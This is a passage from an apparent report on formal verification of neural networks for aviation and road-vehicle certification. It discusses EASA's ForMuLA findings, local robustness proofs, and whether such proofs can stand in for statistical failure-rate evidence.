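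According to the standard, engineers verify local properties more often than global ones, which cover all possible inputs, because local properties are easier to specify. Engineers can specify a global property by defining which values are valid when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. This is harder when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

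EASA reports that ForMuLA identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" with objectives in the agency's AI concept paper. This is encouraging for suppliers, but the report recommends no particular tool, and EASA calls for further work before the methods can handle models with many inputs. The demonstration was also relatively undemanding. Its network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, and maintenance staff use the output on the ground.

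The same use case supplied a benchmark for the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks, with robustness properties that vary between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40%. These changes are large compared with the pixel changes in image benchmarks, but the robustness and monotonicity properties are still local to given points. Even in aviation, then, a favourable view of formal methods does not mean accepting local proofs as a failure rate. The industry's standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov presented *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* at a 2026 conference.

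Hawkins' guide illustrates how a team might structure its evidence for road vehicles under ISO/PAS 8800. It does not record a real assessment, so it cannot show whether assessors in 2025 or 2026 accepted proofs for real products. An assessor given 950 proofs in support of the 95% requirement would have good reason to ask for the labelled test instead, and to count the proofs towards a separate requirement on sensor noise.
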